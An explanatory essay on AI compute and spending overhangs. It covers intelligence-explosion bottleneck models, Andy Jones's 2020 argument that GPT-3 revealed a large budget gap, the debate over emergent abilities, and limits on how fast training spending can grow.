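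In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that models like these describe a "labour explosion", because they count how many AI workers the hardware can run and leave out how intelligent each one is. Ord treats them as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming smarter.

Ord also emphasizes how long each loop takes, from one AI to its successor. However large the improvements are, progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless this interval shrinks towards zero. Training runs can currently take three months or more, which would limit how fast new systems appear. Forethought replies that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to save time. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could finish the training run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better system.

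Trammell adds a condition that r leaves out, which is that the ability to coordinate researchers has to improve along with their number. If it improves at least as fast, the usual result holds. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower, and if it lags too far, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to find out when adding more agents stops helping.

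AI systems can't yet do all of AI research, but they are doing more of it. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI systems completed 1% of research and development work with only broad supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. They conclude that the gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

### Experiments need computing

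The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use computing power. With a fixed number of chips, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a standard economic formula:

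**speed of progress = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Here computing and labour both start at 1, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and computing stays at 1, unlimited labour can raise the speed to at most 2^(−1/ρ) times its current level. That limit is about six times if ρ is −0.4, a value based on an estimate for American manufacturing, and 32 times if ρ is −0.2.

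The note argues that −0.4 is too pessimistic for AI. The economic estimates usually come from about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, and leave out workers who get smarter or think faster. Better researchers could choose experiments more carefully and stop them sooner, and more efficient software would mean each experiment needs less compute.

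A sceptic can answer that small experiments are no use if only tests close to the size of the largest models give reliable results. Such tests grow as models grow, so efficiency gains don't let a lab run more of them. But in the ten years before 2025, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world could run fewer of these tests, yet algorithms kept improving. This is fairly good evidence against a strict limit on progress, but weaker evidence against a partial one, because labs were also hiring many more researchers and buying many more chips.

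Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from how far the labs shifted from staff to computing as computing became cheaper relative to wages. An explosion on fixed hardware is plausible only if this elasticity is above 1, which means that labour can easily replace computing.

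Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave 2.58, which is well above 1. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of total computing, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. With only 27 observations, the data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption especially weakens the second result, because it fixes the number of large experiments that each lab could run.

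It is still unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. In its note on bottlenecks, Forethought gives a tentative 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

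## How did GPT-3 turn the word towards budgets?

In Shulman and Sandberg's gentle case, little computing power is left over when human-level AI arrives. That case depends on people spending as much as they can. In July 2020 Andy Jones argued that companies were spending far less than they could afford, and he called this gap an overhang.

Jones wrote *Are we in an AI overhang?* in response to *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, a post where the pseudonymous writer orthonormal suggested that a hardware overhang might now be less likely. GPT-3 is a fairly good reason to think so if "overhang" has its older meaning. If AI improves mainly because developers train larger models, each improvement uses more computing power, and no single idea will suddenly put all the idle machines to use.

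Jones's definition of an overhang is still close to the old one, and Bostrom could have accepted it with few changes. In an overhang, people have been able to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) for some time, but they haven't because nobody has realised it's possible. When somebody does realise, the resulting AI is far more capable than anyone expected. The definition doesn't mention money, and what people had missed could easily be a new algorithm.

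Jones's argument is almost entirely about money. Jones thought that developers could already build a system orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3, and that GPT-3 would prompt companies like Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger within months. This claim is weaker than the definition requires, because a model could be 100 times larger than GPT-3 without being transformative. Jones left open whether even a thousandfold increase would be enough.

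### Jones's calculation

Jones started with an estimate that GPT-3's computing cost $5 million, and guessed that staff cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. Their combined spending was about $120 billion a year, which Jones rounded to $100 billion. At the same price, a training run 100 times larger would need $500 million of computing, or half a percent of the rounded total. Jones allowed for a cost of $1 billion or more and still found such a run entirely plausible. For comparison, the self-driving car company Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that was much further from making money.

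Gwern made a similar comparison in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, estimating that making GPT-3 a hundred times larger would cost at most about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project.

Jones then asked how cheap computing could get, using petaFLOPS-days as the unit. A petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Jones's higher price is based on the V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that cost about $10,000 and did 30 trillion operations a second. It takes about 33 of them to make a petaFLOPS, and Jones spread their cost over a year:

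33.3 × $10,000 ÷ 365 ≈ $913 per petaFLOPS-day

Jones called this $1,000. The lower price is based on a gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, which cost about $1,000. Jones credited it with 125 trillion operations a second when it used its tensor cores, circuits built for the kind of arithmetic that neural networks need. Eight of these cards make a petaFLOPS:

8 × $1,000 ÷ 365 ≈ $22 per petaFLOPS-day

Jones rounded this to $25. Both calculations are right, given their inputs. According to Gwern, GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, which matches the 3.15 × 10²³ operations worked out earlier. The two prices then give these costs for a single training run:

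| Size of training run | At $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day | At $25 per petaFLOPS-day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Some of Jones's figures are not quite consistent. At $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day, GPT-3 would cost $3.6 million, not $5 million. Later in the post, Jones says a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-3's would take one zettaFLOPS-day (a million petaFLOPS-days) and cost $1 billion. Such a run would actually take 3.64 zettaFLOPS-days, and would cost $1 billion only if the price fell to about $275 per petaFLOPS-day.

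These errors are small compared with the gap between GPT-3's cost and the companies' budgets, at least for the hundredfold run. A later post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, puts GPT-3's cost at between $5 million and $12 million. Even at $12 million, a run 100 times larger would cost $1.2 billion, about 3% of what one of the three companies spent each year. A run 1,000 times larger would cost $12 billion, or 30%. A company might well fund the $1.2 billion run because a few executives were excited about it, but funding the $12 billion run would probably mean giving up other large projects.

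The $25 price is much more doubtful. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost $91,000, and plenty of university groups could have trained it. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks stop people from reaching that price, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. The calculation also covers only the card, running at full speed all year, and leaves out electricity, networking and the rest of the computer.

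One reader objected that researchers usually train a model many times while they adjust its settings, so the total cost is higher than the price of one run. Gwern replied that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full-size GPT-3 only once, a reasonable gamble given the scaling laws. When the researchers found that some test material had got into the training data, they decided not to retrain the model because of the cost.

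### What else could stop a larger run

Jones also listed constraints that money might not remove quickly. OpenAI's scaling research suggested that its trend would break down at around 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at once, and in the simplest design the computation needed rises with the square of a passage's length. Connecting 500,000 chips might be a very different problem from connecting 500. If several companies trained similar models, competition could also eliminate the profits that were supposed to pay for them.

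Gwern answered the first point in the comments under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, saying that the breakdown was a vague estimate, anywhere from about 10,000 to a million petaFLOPS-days, and that GPT-3 was still on the curve. That range is roughly 3 to 275 times GPT-3, so even the optimistic end falls short of Jones's thousandfold run. But a breakdown here would make further gains more expensive rather than end them.

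Jones worried less about data. Jones's rule was that the amount of text should grow with the square root of the computing, so a training run with 1,000 times GPT-3's computing would need about 32 times its 300 billion tokens, or nearly 10 trillion. Jones thought the world's 130 million books alone contained more words than that.

The same rule makes the finished model cheaper to use than Jones expected. Jones estimated that GPT-3 could write 500 pages for a dollar and that a successor trained with 1,000 times the computation would cost $2 a page. But training computation is proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training text. If the text grows 32-fold, the model only has to grow 32-fold too, and a page would cost about six cents.

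Chip supply is probably the most serious problem for a prediction measured in months. Jones estimated that GPT-3 needed about $5 million worth of V100s running for a year, which was 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A run 100 times larger would use a full quarter's sales and still take a year. Finishing it in three months would require four times as many chips, or a whole year's sales. Jones also expected several companies to do this at once.

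A company short of chips could get more work out of each one or use machines it already owned. OpenAI said in 2018 that most neural network computing went into running finished models, so a company could move some of the chips doing that work to training. Google also had chips of its own design. Even so, there was clearly more spare money than spare hardware in 2020, since a company could approve $500 million in an afternoon, while the chips it wanted might not exist yet.

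### Why nobody had paid yet

A commenter under Jones's post asked why Google and its AI company DeepMind hadn't already trained a larger model if it was such a good investment. Neither company was stupid, and Google had invented the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses.

Gwern thought Google Brain and DeepMind didn't believe that scaling up a simple design would work. In Gwern's account, Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, was too practical to spend heavily on speculation without a product in view. DeepMind believed that general intelligence would need something like a copy of the brain, module by module. Each module might be huge and expensive, but researchers would have to invent them one at a time, which could take another decade or two. Only OpenAI was betting that a simple design would become intelligent if it was large enough and had enough data.

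According to Gwern, competitors could have copied GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions", and no amount of money could fix that. Gwern also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that neural networks had needed data, computing and then conviction that the combination would work.

If this is right, the two labs disagreed on much the same question that separates the two versions of overhang. DeepMind thought that important ideas were still missing, as most writers on hardware overhang had. OpenAI thought it already had the method. DeepMind had more money, but money would do much more for a lab with OpenAI's view.

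OpenAI's decision not to retrain GPT-3 fits this picture, because it believed in the method but couldn't easily afford a second run. As a non-profit, it had set up a commercial subsidiary partly so that investors could fund larger models. A spending overhang can therefore end either when people with money come to believe in the method or when its existing supporters raise enough funds.

Gwern's evidence for the lack of conviction was mostly circumstantial. By late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody else had announced a comparable model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. But five months is a short time to plan, fund and train a model that size, and companies don't always announce their work. Two years later, Gwern thought DeepMind had moved towards scaling fairly quickly after GPT-3, judging by when it seemed to have started work on its large language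 model Gopher. Some large models were probably already in progress in 2020 but not yet announced.

DeepMind had also shown that it would spend heavily on a method it trusted. Three years before GPT-3, its Go program AlphaGo Zero had used about half as much computing, by Gwern's figures. Google had trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters, although the model used only a small part of them for any one token. These examples support the claim that Google and DeepMind didn't expect a large, general text predictor to be worth the money, and weaken the broader claim that they were timid about size in general.

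They might have been right. One commenter couldn't think what Google would use GPT-3 for, and doubted that many people there could approve a $15 million project. Another asked whether scaling up the AI methods of 1997 would have produced anything useful. Someone replying in the thread put the chance that Google was right at 30% or more, but argued that a 70% chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology was easily worth a billion dollars. That argument depends heavily on the 70% figure, and being first is worth much less if competitors can copy the result, as Jones had warned.

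Still, Gwern's explanation connects Jones's argument about budgets to Jones's old-fashioned definition. In both, there is something that nobody with enough money has realised, but in the argument about budgets it is a fact about a known method. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be made. Wiener estimated that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it.

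When Hanson and Shulman argued about brain emulation in 2008, they disagreed about how long one project could keep its method secret. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and results, so every rich company could learn at the same time that larger models still performed better. This made it less likely that one small group would get far ahead, and more likely that several large ones would start spending at the same time.

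Knowing something doesn't always lead to action, though. A commenter pointed out that a car executive could have thought electric cars were the future at any time in the previous 15 years, yet the established carmakers changed very slowly. Jones's own forecast of 100-fold projects within months had the same problem, as Jones accepted the following year.

### Was the idea new?

People had noticed decades earlier that the largest computers weren't being used for AI. In one comment, Gwern says the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that nobody would let AI researchers use supercomputers until AI had proved itself.

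Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching a brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). The largest supercomputers of the time could do a few million MIPS and would pass the brain within a decade. But Moravec thought their owners would keep them for physical simulations, because it made no sense to use a rare $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available for much less. AI would have to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000, which Moravec expected in the 2020s.

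Moravec thought AI progress depended on computers getting cheaper, and Gwern added that it also depended on proof that would persuade people to fund it. Falling prices would improve AI gradually without anyone having to change their mind, but if funders are waiting for proof, one impressive result could lead them to spend a lot more at once.

A weakness of Moravec's cost comparison is that it treats the $20 million as the cost of just one artificial person. In the same paper, Moravec expected that large computers, perhaps supercomputers, would train robots' software at the factory and that the makers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. If so, the $20 million would be spread over all the copies, which comes to $20 each for a million copies.

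Moravec also had evidence that AI could go for a long time without using the computing power available. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. The first AI centres had some of the largest computers of their day. As enthusiasm and funding declined, researchers moved to machines that cost a few million dollars, then $100,000, then $10,000. Computing became much cheaper, but spending on each program fell about as fast, so the power available to each program barely grew.

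Chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. For most other AI, conditions improved after 1990, when the computing power available to individual programs grew about 500-fold in eight years, doubling roughly every 11 months. Moravec wrote of old ideas "suddenly sprouting", but the increase came mainly from researchers using better cheap computers, not from a single jump caused by a change of mind.

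It can be hard to tell whether an idle machine reflects a hardware overhang or a spending overhang. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that, by the usual estimates, supercomputers should already be nearly as intelligent as people. He concluded that researchers were missing something fundamental about software. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern later argued that the solution was already known, but nobody would devote years of supercomputer time to neural networks.

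Gwern went further in a footnote, claiming that the world could have produced GPT-3 decades earlier with the computing and scientific budgets it had. Moravec's figures allow a rough check. At 3 million MIPS, a leading supercomputer of 1998 would have needed about 3,300 years to train GPT-3. A government could have bought 3,300 of them at $20 million each and finished in a year, for $66 billion. That assumes that the machines could have worked together efficiently and that one instruction does as much as one of GPT-3's operations. So Gwern's claim might be true for a project on a national scale, but it would have cost about 13,000 times what OpenAI paid. A lack of will doesn't explain much of that gap, since in 1998 the method was still far too expensive to try at that size.

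The clearest forerunner of Jones's argument was OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis usually known as "AI and Compute". It found that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) gives the original estimate of the doubling time as 3.5 months. Better chips contributed, but OpenAI thought the growth came mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

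OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It concluded that absolute limits were still far away. This comparison is very close to the one Jones made two years later, but OpenAI did not use the word "overhang".

The other cause, using more chips at once, is easy to overlook when the focus is on willingness to pay. Between 2014 and 2016, dividing a training run among more chips brought diminishing returns, so even a company with unlimited money and complete faith in neural networks would have gained little from a larger run. New techniques in 2016 and 2017 raised the number of chips a run could use effectively. The spending overhang of 2020 therefore existed partly because of recent technical work, and may itself have been recent.

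Others expected the same trend to end. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examined what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast. As *On AI and Compute* summarises it, the largest experiments were growing 4 to 12 times faster than the computing a dollar could buy. Companies were spending more to make up the difference, and even firms as large as Google and Amazon couldn't keep that up for long.

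Jones and Carey could both be right. At those rates, the cost of the largest run would rise about six- to ninefold a year, so it would grow a thousandfold in three to four years. That is quite soon for the trend to end, but it also means that spending on the next model could still rise by a factor of 1,000, which matters to someone asking how much larger that model could be.

According to the same post that gives the higher cost for GPT-3, the largest training runs doubled in size less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling around ten times in the previous three years. The companies could have afforded far more than $12 million, so a shortage of money can't explain the slowdown. They may have lacked conviction, as Gwern thought, or it may have become harder to use more chips well, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

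Others had noticed the unused money before Jones, including writers on overhangs. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI renting more cloud computing, and Bostrom had imagined a project growing by buying hardware, but both started with an AI that already worked. Two things were new in 2020. A simple, published method had just improved with size, and Jones called the gap between its cost and the available budgets an overhang.

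### One word for two situations

Jones wrote of an "AI overhang", or just an overhang, and nobody in this exchange wrote "spending overhang". Gwern kept the old term "hardware overhang" but used it for things that people could do with existing hardware and budgets and "just don't know or care to do". That phrase covers both the older problem of not knowing how and the newer one of not caring to. One commenter, who admitted to "seeing overhangs everywhere", added an "architecture overhang", a "temporal resolution overhang" and an "inference overhang" in a single comment.

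The two main versions also differ in when the jump comes. In the older texts it usually comes as AI reaches human level, but in Jones's version the spending comes while AI is still well below human level in most respects.

| | Hardware overhang | Spending overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus | Cheap computing that existing software can't use well | Money that could pay for much larger training runs |
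| Missing input | A software insight | Willingness to pay |
| Trigger | Someone finds the method | A result like GPT-3 convinces people with money, or believers raise it |
| Timing | Usually when AI reaches human level | Possibly well before human level, with no guarantee of reaching it |

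## How sudden a jump does the spending version predict?

The spending version predicts a few years of unusually fast growth in training compute, then a slowdown. How sudden the jump would be depends on how much room there is for larger budgets, how quickly developers use that room, and how much capability each increase adds. Jones's 2020 argument was mostly about the first of these, and someone could be right about it but wrong about the other two.

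### The same overhang at different speeds

Suppose spending on the largest training run rises from $5 million, Jones's figure for GPT-3, to $1 billion. That is a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings. A company could in principle make the whole increase in a single step. Spending could also double once a year, or every 3.5 months, which was OpenAI's original estimate for the growth of the largest training runs after 2012.

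| How spending grows | Time to reach $1 billion | Increase between models released six months apart |
|---|---|---|
| In one step | One project | 200-fold |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 27 months | 3.3-fold |
| Doubling every year | 7.6 years | 1.4-fold |

The first row looks like a jump and the last looks like an ordinary trend, although the companies could afford the same amount in both. If "soon" in the definition of an overhang means within a year, the overhang is 200 in the first row, about 11 in the second and 2 in the third.

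Chips also improve as spending rises. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, it buys about 13 times as much after 7.6 years, so the billion-dollar run at the end of the slow route would use about 2,600 times GPT-3's compute. The slow route leads to a larger model, but by then it is hard to separate the effect of the spending overhang from normal hardware progress.

Jones expected projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 on a timescale of months, which he later took to mean at most 18 months. A 100-fold increase in 18 months requires doubling every 2.7 months, which is faster than the record growth of the 2010s.

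Nine months after the post, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a project with anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". Jones still thought a tenfold increase within 18 months was quite possible, but a hundredfold one was very unlikely. Budgets could still grow by orders of magnitude, Jones thought, but the people who controlled them had turned out to be much harder to convince. Jones had dropped everything to work on AI safety, and had also assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 about as strongly, but didn't know anyone else who had done the same.

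This is good evidence that the size of a spending overhang is a poor predictor of how fast it will close. Jones could calculate the gap between GPT-3's cost and the companies' budgets, but not how long executives would take to change their minds.

### Why nobody can spend the money at once

In a spending overhang, even a company fully convinced that it should spend more still has to get the chips, whereas in a hardware overhang the machines already exist.

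Chips were probably a little less scarce than Jones thought. CRN's *Nvidia Data Center Sales Soar As Hyperscalers Adopt A100 GPU* puts Nvidia's data-centre sales at $1.1 billion for the quarter in which OpenAI was preparing to announce GPT-3. GPT-3's hardware was therefore worth about 0.5% of a quarter's sales, rather than Jones's 1%. At that rate, a 100-fold run lasting a year would need about 45% of a quarter's sales, which one rich company might just be able to buy.

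But three companies that each wanted to finish such a run in three months would need $2 billion worth of chips apiece. Together, that equals all of Nvidia's data-centre sales for about 16 months.

They would also bid up the price. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) noted that excess demand was already pushing graphics chips to two or three times their retail price. If prices double, $1 billion buys 100 times GPT-3's compute instead of 200 times. A rush to use a spending overhang therefore shrinks it, at least when it is measured in compute rather than dollars.

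Existing supercomputers wouldn't have helped much. According to Lohn and Musser, GPT-3 needed a system that was effectively one of the five largest in the world. Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, could have trained GPT-3 in a little over a week at full speed. A run 200 times larger would have taken it four and a half years.

Chipmakers can expand, but this also takes time. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion for the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, about 68 times the figure from six years earlier. Even this very rapid growth is roughly one doubling a year, as in the slowest row of the table.

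The wait also gets longer as the sums get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait at different levels of investment in computing:

| Investment in computing | What the developer has to do | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
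| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Get a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

By these estimates, the first 200-fold increase, from $5 million to $1 billion, would be quicker than a second, to $200 billion, which would probably run into the limits of the world's chip factories. The estimates are for a chip industry far larger than the one Jones was writing about, so even the first increase would have been slower in 2020. They also cover all of a lab's computing, and a lab can grow its largest training run faster than its total computing for a year or two by giving that run a bigger share.

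Epoch AI also doubts that investors would pay for everything in advance. Because the returns are uncertain, investors will probably fund a tenfold increase, see what the new model earns, then decide about the next. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. If the first wait is half a year, three tenfold steps take at least 4.5 years (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5), while ordering the whole thousandfold increase at the start would take only 2.5 years.

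These waits can be shortened. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, and a government in a hurry could spend heavily without waiting for proof of returns. A faster burst is therefore possible, but it would take unusual determination.

All of this delay comes before or during the training run. The same cluster can then run many copies of the new model, so this last step could be as quick as in a hardware overhang, even if everyone saw the data centre being built.

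### What a 200-fold increase buys

The 2020 scaling law predicts a fairly modest jump. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, 200 times the compute multiplies the loss by 200^(−0.05), or about 0.77, a cut of 23%.

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model with a loss of 2 (an invented figure) typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%. Cutting the loss by 23% raises this to about 22%. That is a real improvement, but nothing in the formula suggests a point where the model suddenly becomes far better.

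Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending but pointed out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The version of the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022 includes a floor for the loss, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. More compute reduces only the part of the loss above that floor.

If capability tracked loss, even buying all the extra compute at once would produce only a moderately better model. A sudden jump would require some abilities to improve much faster than the average.

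### Why particular abilities might jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples where this seemed to happen. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays close to random guessing as models grow, then rises well above it past some threshold. GPT-3 models could do almost no three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed 68 billion for the same kind of arithmetic.

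Their most relevant example for overhangs is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The full-size GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested trying another. But Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times as much training compute, so the task had required more spending rather than a new design.

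Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most such jumps come from the scoring. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model's top choice is the right option, so neither gives credit for getting closer.

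*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows how this works with a task of r steps, where the model gets each step right with probability q:

**chance of completing the task = q^r**

For a ten-step task, raising q, the chance of success on each step, from 50% to 80% lifts the chance of finishing the task from 0.1% to only 11%, while raising it from 80% to 99% lifts that chance to 90%. Someone who looks only at finished tasks sees little progress and then a leap, although the model was improving throughout.

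Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers by how many digits were wrong instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also used more test questions and found that even the small models got some answers exactly right, but too rarely for a short test to detect.

However, all-or-nothing scoring alone can't turn a 23% cut in loss into a large jump in the success rate. In their model, the chance of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so if the loss on every token of an answer falls by 23%, a success rate of P becomes P^0.77. A rate of 1% rises to 3%, 10% rises to 17%, and 50% rises to 59%, however long the answer is. For a large jump, the loss on that task has to fall much faster than the average. This is quite plausible, because much of the average loss comes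 from words that nobody could predict with certainty, while a sum has only one right answer. A model that learns to add can almost eliminate its loss on sums with hardly any effect on the average.

All-or-nothing scores are also often the ones people care about. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless. If the reply is right, the improvement is easier to predict, but its practical effects could be just as abrupt.

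Other researchers found jumps that better scoring didn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. It reports this pattern on all three scores it used. Two of them give credit for moving closer to the right answer, including one that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear.

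Researchers also dispute what counts as a jump. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula gives this series an emergence score of 8.5, which is below their threshold, though most people would call the last step a jump.

More recent work suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. On long addition problems, models of the same size often fell into two groups, one that had learned the method and one that hadn't, with few in between. The groups remained under a continuous score. But as models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Someone who trains only one model of each size would see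 a sudden jump at the first size where the model happened to learn the method.

They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers in 80 ways and retrained each version on a mixture of news and exam questions. Only some versions learned to give an answer in the right format. A model three times the size learned the format every time.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes in a model's attention heads when an ability appears. Attention heads are the parts of a network that pick out which earlier tokens are relevant to the next one. In a task where the model had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny for much of training and then rose sharply. At the same moment, several heads switched from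 spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the right tokens. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the ability.

The jumps came at random times, but larger models made them earlier on average and more reliably. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, less than 1/400 the size of GPT-3, so the same process may not explain abilities as broad as programming. Still, the jumps show how a model can gain skills suddenly while its loss curve stays smooth. The overall loss averages over a huge number of skills, so it falls smoothly even if each skill arrives abruptly at a different time.

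It remains hard to predict which abilities a larger model will have. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. But Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, point to the finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when nobody can predict those abilities.

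If that holds for very large models, how quickly developers spend the money makes little difference to what a model can do at a given loss, but it greatly affects how much warning people get. Wei and colleagues list thresholds ranging from about 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer who increases compute 200-fold in one step could pass many of these at once, with no models in between to show which abilities are starting to appear. If compute doubled yearly instead, people would have time to test several models along the way.

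### A burst with a ceiling

Spending can grow faster than hardware improves only for a limited time. One way to see this is to split the computing that goes into AI into two parts:

**computing for AI = AI's share of all computing × all computing**

The spending version predicts a single period of rapid growth between two slower ones. While AI's share of computing is small and steady, its computing grows only as fast as computing in general. When investors become interested, the share rises and AI's computing grows much faster. But the share can't go above 100%, and in practice it will stop well short of that. Growth then falls back to the general rate, from a much higher level.

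A very fast transition would also end very soon, because spending would reach a ceiling. Lohn and Musser extended the trend of the 2010s, using a doubling time of 3.4 months, and found that by June 2026 the largest training run would cost more than the entire US economy produces in a year. If the price of computing halved every two years, this would happen 11 months later. They argued that the trend had to break well before then. At that pace, raising the ceiling tenfold would extend the trend by less than a year.

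Vladimir Nesov's 2025 post *Slowdown After 2028* applies the same reasoning to more recent numbers. Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, while price-performance was improving only about 1.4-fold. Higher spending accounted for most of the difference. If the trend continued, a leading training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more useful by then.

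Between 2022 and 2028, this would make training systems about 2,000 times more powerful. If funding then stopped growing, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years. It would probably also achieve less, because developers would already have used most of the available natural text.

A commenter thought this was too pessimistic because chip factories would keep expanding after the rush. The commenter guessed that growth would be about 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. Others expected chipmakers to cut their large profit margins when demand weakened. Nesov calculated that this would save less than three years, and only once. Either change would shorten the slow period but leave the overall shape much the same.

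*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a later forum comment, puts the turning point at about 10 gigawatts of computing per company, half of it for training. Beyond that point, it predicts that compute for the main training run will grow little faster than price-performance.

Longer training runs are another source of growth that can't last. According to Epoch AI's *longest training run*, the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips, which would again cost more money.

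AI progress might not slow as soon as spending does. Another commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if labs stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of improvement in algorithms would take two or three years to halve, because researchers would still be learning to use what they had. A slowdown in compute by 2029 might therefore become obvious only in 2031 or 2032.

The ceiling could also move. In 2020 Jones thought what happened after a 1,000-fold increase would depend on what the models could do. If they were clearly better than people at a wide range of paid work, investors would put in far more, and governments might join them. Jones noted that the Apollo programme's share of the economy would be worth about $1 trillion today. If the models could design better algorithms and chips, growth might not slow to its old rate. Otherwise, Jones expected progress to return to the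 slower pace of hardware improvement in the 2010s.

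## Did the new meaning replace the old one?

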